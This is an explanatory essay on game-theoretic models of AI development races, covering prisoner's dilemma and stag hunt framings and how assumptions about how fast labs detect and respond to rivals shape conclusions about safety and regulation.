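# How Fast Can Labs Change Course? Timing Assumptions in Models of AI Races and Cooperation

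## When a model lets a lab change its mind

In an AI race, several developers, whether companies or states, compete to be first to build a very capable AI system, and each can move faster by taking less care. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They list the players and what each can do, assign a number to every outcome, and work out which outcomes would last.

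A model also has to specify when a player can observe its rivals and change its own behavior. In some models, a lab decides once. In others, labs gradually adopt strategies that have worked well for their peers, and in a more recent group, a lab can change speed at any instant. A conclusion such as "labs will cut corners" or "regulation would help" may hold under only some of these assumptions. So it is worth asking whether each result would still hold if labs adapted faster or more slowly than the model assumes. A race between two labs is enough to introduce the few terms needed for that question.

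### Two labs, two actions

Labs A and B each choose to play safe, which means spending time on testing and precautions, or unsafe, which means skipping them to move faster. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a lab, and a symmetric game of this kind has four. Both labs get R (the reward) if both play safe and P (the punishment) if both play unsafe. If only one plays unsafe, it gets T (the temptation) and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff).

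*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns payoffs to two actors who either race or hold back. The payoffs illustrate the view that racing serves a nation's self-interest, which the paper then argues against. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A plays unsafe** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the action that gives a lab the highest payoff, given what the other lab does. If B plays safe, A gets 3 by playing safe and 4 by playing unsafe. If B plays unsafe, A gets 0 by playing safe and 2 by playing unsafe. Unsafe is A's best response either way. B faces the same payoffs, so both labs play unsafe and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both played safe. This outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing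 only its own choice. The same reasoning applies to any game with the ordering T > R > P > S, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Each lab's best response depends only on the order of the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, to reflect catastrophic risks that they think advocates of racing understate. This makes the race worse for everyone, but each lab's best response is still to race, because 4 is still greater than 3 and 1 is still greater than 0.

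If T instead falls from 4 to 2, A earns 3 by playing safe against a safe rival and 2 by cutting corners, so safe is the best response to safe. Against an unsafe rival, A still does better by cutting corners, which earns 2 rather than 0. The game now has two Nash equilibria, one with both labs safe and one with both unsafe, and both labs prefer the first. This is a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The matrix in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* has the same structure, with 2 for a shared stag, 1 for a hare and 0 for a hunter who waits for the stag alone.

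In a stag hunt, a lab's best choice depends on what it believes its rival will do. Suppose A thinks B will play safe with probability q. Playing safe then earns A an average of 3q, while playing unsafe earns 2 whatever B does, so A should play safe once q exceeds two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma above, playing unsafe earns an average of 2 + 2q, which is more than 3q for every possible q, so A should play unsafe however confident it is in B, at least if the labs meet only once.

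*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, gives one reason T might fall, which is that the winning lab may lose control of what it has built. Suppose winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and a loss of control is worth −D to both labs. If neither builds, both get zero. A lab that builds alone wins safely with probability 1 − p and loses control with probability p, so its payoff T is (1 − p)W − pD. T is positive, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, as long as p is below W/(W + D). If W is 10 and D is 90, that threshold is 10%. At a 5% risk, building alone is worth 5, which beats mutual restraint. At 20%, building alone is worth −10, so a lab does better to hold back if its rival does. But holding back while the rival builds is worth −26, so each lab would still build if it expected the other to, which makes the game a stag hunt. Labs act on their own estimates of p,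 so two labs that disagree about the danger may be playing different games.

Modelers have not settled which game fits AI races. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for both games in one model of two states that can race or pause. In its Preemption world, racing is the only stable outcome. In its Trust world, both states prefer a joint pause, but each fears pausing alone.

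Lab leaders have given a little testimony about their preferences, though only in non-binding remarks on stage. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so." In that answer he ranked joint restraint (R) above racing while the others pause (T), as a player in a stag hunt would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said, "I would prefer that." Read strictly, this is weaker evidence, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers joint restraint to a joint race.

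### Changing an action, revising a strategy

In the models so far, each lab chooses only once. The prisoner's dilemma, however, began as a repeated game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues in 1950 to play it a hundred times in a row. Repeated play requires distinguishing actions from strategies, which are easy to confuse in a single round. An action is what a lab does at one moment, while a strategy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, including situations that may never come up.

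Suppose two labs race, and from the second round on each copies what its rival did in the round before. One opens with a safe move, a strategy that *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes in its race model as "conditionally safe". The other opens with an unsafe move, a strategy that *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added later.

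| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab A (opens safe, then copies)** | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| **Lab B (opens unsafe, then copies)** | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |

An observer would see two companies reversing their safety policy every round, forever, even though neither has changed its strategy. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first table, each company alternates between earning 0 and 4. Its average is 2, which is no better than if both had cut corners throughout.

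Suppose A revises its strategy after the first round, replacing its old rule with a rule of always playing safe. B, still copying, plays safe from round 2 on, and both labs earn 3. The old rule would have kept A's behavior changing, so this revision makes it steadier. Counting how often a lab changes its behavior therefore does not measure how often it revises its strategy.

Models differ in whether they let players respond to each other's actions, let strategies spread through a population, or both. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains the distinction well. In a repeated game, a player can use its current move to reward or punish what the other did before. In an evolutionary game, the members of a population play one another, and those with higher payoffs "reproduce" faster, which shifts the mix of strategies.

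Repeated play does not by itself lead to restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that repeated play intensifies the competition. The usual hope is that players who will meet again have reason to cooperate, but this depends on how soon each can see and respond to what the other does.

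### Four clocks

"How fast do things move?" can mean four different things in a race.

- **Race length** is the time, or the number of rounds, until somebody wins the prize.
- **Interaction frequency** is how often the labs make choices that affect one another.
- **Detection lag** is the time between a rival's change of conduct and the moment others learn of it.
- **Response lag** is the time from learning of the change to altering one's own conduct, and it covers both making the decision and carrying it out.

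The two lags together make up the reaction lag. Suppose a race lasts 24 months and the labs reset their plans every quarter, which gives eight rounds. On the first day, B quietly halves its safety testing. A finds out four months later, when B releases a model, and then needs five months to debate its response, reassign staff and change its own schedule. The reaction lag is nine months, so B has the advantage for three eighths of the race. In an eight-month race, the same lag would leave A no time to respond, so how much a lag matters depends on the length of the race.

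Models built on rounds tend to tie a lab's reaction time to the length of a round. A lab that copies its rival does so in the very next round, so its reaction lag is one round by construction. That lag is short if a round represents a week and long if it represents a year. The equations are the same in both cases, so the reader has to decide how long a round lasts.

Fudenberg and Koh model the detection lag explicitly in two papers. In *Racing to Ruin*, when a firm stops, its rival learns of it after a random delay averaging 1/ω, where a larger ω means a more transparent industry. Their second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has a version with a fixed lag L between a firm's internal progress and the deployment that reveals it. Firms in both models can act immediately on what they learn, so the response lag is zero.

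The period over which a modeler adds up the payoffs also matters. In the race model of Han and colleagues, two labs share a revenue of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, safety costs a lab 1, and an unsafe lab moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If nobody exposes unsafe labs, a lab earns T = 2.4 in a single round for playing unsafe against a safe rival, P = 2 when both are unsafe, R = 1 when both are safe, and S = 0.6 for playing safe against an unsafe rival. Two unsafe labs earn more than two safe ones, so a single round contains no dilemma; game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Joint safety can pay more only when the payoffs are added up over the whole race, because the more often a lab plays unsafe, the more likely it is to suffer a setback that makes it lose everything it has earned.

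Han and colleagues stress the "time-scale" of the race, by which they mean its length rather than the speed at which labs adapt. They measure it by W, the number of development rounds to the prize, and compare the prize per round, B/W, with b, the ordinary revenue from each round. They use B = 10,000 and b = 4. When W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the revenue, and they call this the early regime. When W is one million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and ordinary revenue matters more. In both regimes, a lab that copies its rival does so one round later. A "short time-scale" in such a paper therefore means that the prize is few rounds away, not that labs can change course quickly.

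### Three assumptions about timing

The oldest of the three assumptions is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where each team picks a single level of safety between 0 and 1. The table shows it alongside the other two.

| Timing assumption | Model | When conduct can change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | Armstrong and colleagues | Never, once each team has picked its safety level | Watching rivals, answering them, correcting a mistake |
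| Slow imitation | Han and colleagues | Actions: each round, for labs that copy their rival's last move. Strategies: when one player imitates a better-paid one | Foresight, and any delay in seeing or answering a rival beyond one round |
| Continuous response | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | At any instant, to any speed from a full stop to the maximum | The time and cost of deciding on a change and carrying it out |

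The model in the first row is less rigid as Armstrong and colleagues describe it than in its equations. They suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by reducing their safety a little at a time, each in response to the others. They acknowledge in a footnote that this process could be modelled, but they go straight to its end point. The equations leave out the gradual reductions, so they can't represent a lab that stops halfway.

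In the second row, players compare strategies by their average payoff over all the rounds of a race, so a lab that imitates is judging complete races. An actual lab may never have several complete races to judge.

The firms in the third row can change speed faster than any real company, yet they never revise their strategies. Each firm's strategy is a rule that assigns a speed to every possible history of the race, so it already includes every reversal of course the model permits. The copying lab also follows a fixed rule, but its rule is much simpler and it acts in rounds.

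The models also omit things that have little to do with timing. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that existing models rely on winner-takes-all races and neglect the users and institutions around the developers. The first criticism doesn't apply to Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which both firms keep earning profits as long as no disaster occurs. The second applies to all three models in the table, though the 2019 race model comes closest to addressing it, with a fixed chance in each round that someone exposes an unsafe lab, which then earns nothing for that round. A lab may also change course because a court, a customer or its own staff forces it to, and the relevant lag is then how long they take to act.

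## The view that labs commit early and change slowly

Armstrong and colleagues let each team in their model decide only once how careful to be, though no real company does this. A weaker version of the assumption is easier to defend. A lab may be free to change its mind, but if undoing its main choices takes nearly as long as the race, its first choice is close to final. If a lab needs eighteen months to rebuild its safety work in a two-year race, a model with one decision fits it better than a model with a new decision every week.

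### Why a first choice might last

One reason to expect slow change comes from sociology. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organizations survive by being reliable and by being able to account for what they do. Reliability depends on stable routines, which are hard to change, so competition tends to favor rigid organizations over flexible ones. Hannan and Freeman considered an organization inert if it reorganizes much more slowly than its surroundings change, so a company that needs a year to restructure might be inert in AI but not in cement.

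They expected older organizations to be more inert, and changes to an organization's core, such as its mission or main technology, to raise its risk of failure. Patent citations give the first claim some support, since they show that older firms shift their technological position more slowly than younger ones. Later theorists explained the second claim by a cascade, in which a change in one unit forces changes in the units that depend on it, and so on through the organization. For example, a lab that doubled its safety testing might also have to move its release dates, renegotiate with customers and set its researchers new targets.

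Critics reply that managers see threats coming and act on them, and a large literature on adaptation studies such deliberate changes. Even researchers in Hannan and Freeman's tradition came to give change within existing organizations as much weight as founding and failure. Other writers describe long stable periods broken by short bursts of reorganization, which would mean that a lab could look committed for a year and then change course in a month. Several of the leading AI labs are also young, and Hannan and Freeman's own theory implies that young organizations should find change easier.

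Economists have a separate argument about commitment. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a player can gain by giving up some of its freedom. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to plan for a fight. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole applied the idea to investment in *Capital as a Commitment* (1983). A firm that sinks money into capacity it can't resell changes its future incentives, and rivals who see the capacity will plan around it.

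This argument is weaker for an AI data center than for a steel mill, because the same chips can train a new model, serve customers or run safety experiments. A data center commits a lab to having and paying for computing power, but the lab can still decide how much of that power to use for moving faster. Even so, the bills may make a slowdown hard to afford.

Irreversibility also affects when firms invest, because a firm that cannot undo an investment usually gains by waiting for more information. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AI race as a real option, meaning a right to invest now or later, and finds that competition can outweigh the benefit of waiting. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so.

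The size of the prize may also leave no time to change course. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) begins with two countries that choose simultaneously, and only once, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them then builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can replace human thinking on most tasks. If building AGI first brings a decisive advantage, the loser has no later round in which to respond. Even labs that react quickly might then get only one decision near the end of the race.

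### *Racing to the Precipice*, step by step

The model of Armstrong and colleagues has n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and it runs in four steps.

1. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters far more than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions.
2. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
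3. Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't matter, because only the first AI counts.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

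Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and a team values its own success e more than a rival's. So the team gains εse/μ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

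s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if that number exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5.

The gain from cutting corners includes s, so labs have less reason to cut them as everyone becomes more reckless. Winning is worth little if it will probably lead to catastrophe, so labs stop lowering safety before it reaches the minimum.

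In the second case, each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. It then chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams take fewer risks. In the third case, everyone knows every capability, and the teams' choices depend on the lead Δ of the best team over the second best. To win, the second team would have to set its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that level of safety without giving its rival a reason to undercut it.

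Putting numbers into the three formulas gives the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

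Enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is then about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

In this model, the danger is never greater when teams lack information about capability than when they have it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real research groups were close to lacking it, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now publish test scores with their models, which brings them closer to the third case. No team in the model sees another's safety level before choosing its own, so the finding that information about capability is dangerous has no bearing on whether labs should monitor one another's conduct.

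### How many firms, and with what resources

Abraham and colleagues object that this model leaves out the incentives behind a player's decision to invest. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses part of that gap. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

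They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Wioletta Dziuda explained why firms race despite the expected harm to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

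The cutoff also matters for policies that restrict computing power or other resources. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the cutoff. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, because they can then put more into safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated market.

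The effect of extra competitors isn't settled, even among these authors. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but that each additional one reduces recklessness. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity, and whether that level is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player.

Comparing markets of different sizes also can't show what happens when a new firm enters halfway through a race. The incumbents would have to notice the entrant and change their plans, and how much they sped up would depend on how long that took.

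### A constant share of computing power

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs makes a single choice, the share x of its computing power that it devotes to making its models more capable, and keeps that share throughout the period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

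Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles its pace. With the paper's numbers, the takeoff period lasts

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)) months.

If the share x is 50%, the period lasts 18 months. Halving the share to 25% adds only about four months, because a slower lab reaches the later stages with more chips. Labs would have to cut the share to 0.06% to extend the period to 69 months.

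The model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet. Slower development raises the total hazard by exposing labs to dangerous systems for more months, but lowers it by letting them learn more about safety before they reach the most dangerous ones. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. In the main calibration, this value rises with the research share, so the first steps away from full speed reduce the total hazard the most.

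A lab weighs that saving against what it loses by arriving a month later. It loses 0.25% to discounting, since money is worth less the later it arrives. It loses another 2.5% because its odds of commercial leadership fall, as a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The lab counts only a third of the hazard from its own research, because the other two labs bear the rest, so it stops delaying once another month saves less than three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule for all three labs, delay doesn't change any lab's odds and the industry counts the whole hazard, so delay remains worthwhile until another month saves only 0.25%.

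| Situation | Labs accept delay until a month saves | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

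The first row consists mostly of inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would pick the assumed 50%. The other rows are the model's results. A common rule that allowed at most a year's delay would reduce the risk much less than the full 69 months would, leaving a 47% chance of catastrophe.

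The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 6% depends on whether Gan removes it first or second. If he removes it first, the risk falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If he first makes each lab count its full hazard, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the weight of every private reason to hurry. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead, the contest's share is 69% if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, for an average of 44%, so the shared hazard matters slightly more than the contest.

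The share of computing power that labs put into research also rises steeply with the number of labs, from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95% with four, which is all that remains after safety. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as the number of labs grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

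Requiring every lab to spend 25% on safety lowers the risk only to 54%, because racing labs raise their research share to 75%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, will not slow the race.

Publishing research would work better in the model. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard its research added, so labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. A delay before publication would give the publishing lab a head start and restore some of the competition.

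The model can't always reproduce the race it was built to explain. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, 50% is not an equilibrium, however strong the contest. The same 75% risk is then concentrated in fewer months, so hurrying through them avoids more danger. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by nearly stopping or by going as fast as possible. The model also fails to reproduce the race if full speed carries less than about a 12% risk, if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from having dangerous systems in use rather than from training stronger ones, or if a year's pause would still leave a risk above about 49%.

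Some of these cases are plausible. The AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, and the model fails in part of that range. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, also below the limit, though Gan notes that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. Labs can still race where the model fails to fit. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their computing power into research.

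### What changes if a lab can look and then revise

The safety levels that teams choose in *Racing to the Precipice* form a Nash equilibrium, so no team would want to change its own level after seeing the others'. The outcome can be very different if one team chooses first, in public, and can't change its choice later.

When two teams with full enmity, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities choose their safety levels simultaneously, both pick 1/2. If team A instead irrevocably sets its safety at 1 before team B chooses, B wins with probability 1 − b²/2, where b is B's safety level. B's expected payoff is then b(1 − b²/2), which is highest at about b = 0.82. B chooses more safety than before because it is now the likely winner, so it has more to lose from an accident and less need to take risks. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. A wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff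 rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because it no longer causes accidents when it wins.

This depends on A being unable to revise its choice. If A could revise after seeing B at 0.82, its best choice would be about 0.70. B would respond with 0.62, A with 0.57, and both would keep moving back toward 1/2. This is the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe in words. In this example, a lab's promise is believable only if the lab can't change course, even if its intentions are the same either way.

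The same rigidity can lock in a dangerous race. Suppose A is stuck with a reckless program at a safety level of 0.2. B's best response drops to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises to 74%. After seeing B's choice, A would prefer a level of about 0.47. Both teams end up worse off than if they had chosen freely. So whether inertia helps or harms depends on what a lab was doing when it became hard to change.

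Commitment can matter even when everyone knows who is ahead. At an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the formula Δ/e gives the leader a safety level of only 0.2. If the leader could publicly commit to complete safety, the second team would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9. The leader would lose the race, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to about 0.45, because at this enmity a rival's success is worth half as much to it as its own. At full enmity, a rival's success is worth nothing to the leader, so it would prefer to win at a low safety level.

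Commitments can also be useful in the newer models, though the models differ in how strongly rivals respond. In UChicago Harris's account, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down, and everyone may be better off. Gan finds a smaller effect. When one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06% and keeps it there, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

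In Gan's model, a small act of restraint by one lab may even lead its rivals to speed up. They slow down only if the prize for commercial leadership is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the ratio in Gan's calibration, so a small step has no effect on the other labs. The threshold rises to 8 with four labs and 15 with five, so rivals are less likely to follow a small step when there are more labs.

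The restrained lab in this calculation can't break its promise. If it could choose again, it would speed up, because one month of delay at the slow pace saves far less than the 8.3% a racing lab demands. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold. Something would have to make the slower pace hard to abandon. A lab that had promised most of its chips to customers for the next two years would find it harder to speed up again than one that had only announced a slower schedule. Rivals would also have to be able to see the contracts, and to believe that the lab couldn't buy its way out of them.

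Letting labs vary their pace would change Gan's common rule as well. A constant share slows them at every stage, including the early ones where waiting is relatively safe. Under his formula for a pause, in which computing power stays fixed, an industry that stopped for about 43 months at the very start and then ran at full speed would face the same 6% risk but finish in 61 months instead of 69.

Waiting until the danger is obvious would work poorly as a replacement for that early pause. In the 18-month race, AI reaches the halfway point of Gan's capability scale only after about 15 months, and the last three months account for three quarters of the total hazard. A lab that began to reconsider at month 15 and needed three months to act would change course just as the race ended.

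## The view that conduct spreads by imitation

The labs in *Racing to the Precipice* and in Gan's model work out their best choice in advance. In the race model by Han and colleagues, each lab follows a rule about safety, sees how well it does under that rule, and sometimes switches to the rule of a lab that is doing better. No lab predicts what its rivals will do next. Whether the industry becomes careful or reckless depends on which rules labs copy.

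This view relies on evolutionary game theory. In *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), Han traces the method to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on contests between animals. In models of an industry, successful strategies spread through imitation rather than reproduction.

### The race

As in the earlier example, two labs share revenue of b each round in proportion to their speed. A safe lab pays c per round and needs W rounds to finish, while an unsafe lab pays nothing, moves s times as fast and needs only W/s rounds. The first lab to finish wins the prize B, and the labs split it if they finish at the same time.

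A lab that cuts corners in every round has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and a lab that does so in half the rounds has half that probability. In each round, an unsafe lab also has a probability p_fo of being exposed.

Each lab follows one of three strategies. A lab playing Always Safe or Always Unsafe never changes its conduct. A lab playing Conditionally Safe starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

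The payoffs for a single round are R = b/2 − c, P = b/2, T = sb/(s + 1) and S = b/(s + 1) − c. Adding the prize and the risk of disaster gives each strategy's average payoff per round over a whole race. The table assumes that nobody exposes unsafe labs.

| Strategy | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | B/2W + R | S | B/2W + R |
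| **Always Unsafe** | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + T) | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + P) | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + T in the first round, then P) |
| **Conditionally Safe** | B/2W + R | S in the first round, then P | B/2W + R |

B is multiplied by s because an unsafe lab collects the prize after fewer rounds, which makes the prize worth more per round. With the paper's usual numbers (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000), a race of 100 rounds and a p_r of 60%, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma: two safe labs earn 51 each, two unsafe labs earn about 31 each, and an unsafe lab earns 61 against a safe one, which earns 0.6.

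### How a strategy spreads

The simulated industry has 100 labs, and a lab's payoff is its average against all the others. From time to time, one lab compares itself with another. If the first earns f_B and the second earns f_A, the first copies the second's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β(f_A − f_B)]).

The selection intensity β determines how strongly the difference in payoffs affects whether one lab copies another. At β = 0, the lab copies the other 50% of the time, whatever their payoffs. At β = 0.1, which Han and colleagues use in most of their examples, it copies a lab that earns 10 more about 73% of the time and a lab that earns 10 less about 27% of the time. Labs can therefore make mistakes, but they do so less often when β is higher.

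*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes selection intensity as how quickly agents learn to adopt their peers' successful behavior. In this formula, however, β affects what a lab does when it compares itself with another, not how often it makes the comparison. Raising β from zero to infinity only doubles the chance of copying a lab with a higher payoff, from 50% to 100%. Labs that compare results every week can have the same β as labs that compare them every ten years.

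Copying can't bring back a strategy that has died out, so labs also try strategies at random, with a small probability μ. Han and colleagues assume that μ is so small that the industry always settles on a single strategy before the next random trial. Each new strategy therefore either disappears or spreads to every lab. The probability that it spreads to every lab is called the fixation probability.

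These probabilities determine the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the industry spends in each state over a very long run. Suppose an unsafe newcomer converts a safe industry once in 10 attempts, and a safe newcomer converts an unsafe industry once in 90. If both kinds of attempt are equally frequent, the industry will be unsafe 90% of the time.

### The two thresholds in a short race

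When a race is short, the prize per round is so much larger than ordinary revenue that only the terms containing B matter. Dividing those terms by B/2W leaves a simple game.

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

A safe industry earns more than an unsafe one if 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r), or

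p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether labs will actually become safe is a separate question. Han and colleagues answer it with risk dominance. One strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to use either of them. In a large population with rare exploration, the risk-dominant strategy is also the more likely of the two to take over from the other, whatever the value of β. Always Safe is risk-dominant if 1 + 0 is greater than 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), or

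p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which divide short races into three zones.

- Below 0.33, in the innovation zone, unsafe development pays the industry more, and imitation leads to it.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, in the dilemma zone, the labs would all earn more if they were safe, but imitation favors unsafe development.
- Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, safe development pays more and imitation favors it.

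Han and colleagues conclude that short races need regulation only in the dilemma zone. Enforcing safety would change nothing in the compliance zone and would reduce the labs' earnings in the innovation zone.

That last recommendation calls for caution, because "social welfare" in the model is the labs' average payoff and excludes effects on anyone else. A disaster wipes out only the unsafe lab's own earnings, so the industry can count as better off for cutting corners even when the risk of disaster is 30%. An extension in which safe rivals also lose their earnings does not change either threshold of the short race, and it still leaves out the public.

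Exposing unsafe labs doesn't move the thresholds either. An exposed lab loses one round's revenue but keeps its chance at the prize, which is what matters in a short race. Adding competitors raises only the second threshold. With N labs in the same race, the first stays at 1 − 1/s and the second becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. When s = 1.5, the second threshold is 0.78 with two labs and 0.94 with five. It rises because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe lab, and a single unsafe lab can take the prize from all the safe ones.

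The dilemma zone also contains two different games. Always Unsafe is the best response to a safe rival only while 2s(1 − p_r) is greater than 1, which for s = 1.5 means a risk below 0.67. Labs therefore face a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.67, and a stag hunt when it is above 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, no lab in a safe industry would gain by cutting corners, but the model still predicts that the industry will end up unsafe.

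### Losing by half a step

Copying a rival's last move is a good way to sustain cooperation in many repeated games, but it hardly helps in the short race, where the thresholds for Conditionally Safe are the same as for Always Safe.

A Conditionally Safe lab completes one step in the first round, while its unsafe rival completes 1.5. Both move at the same speed from the second round on, so the gap stays at half a step until the end of the race. In a race of 100 steps with a prize of 10,000, the unsafe lab finishes first by half a step and takes the whole prize.

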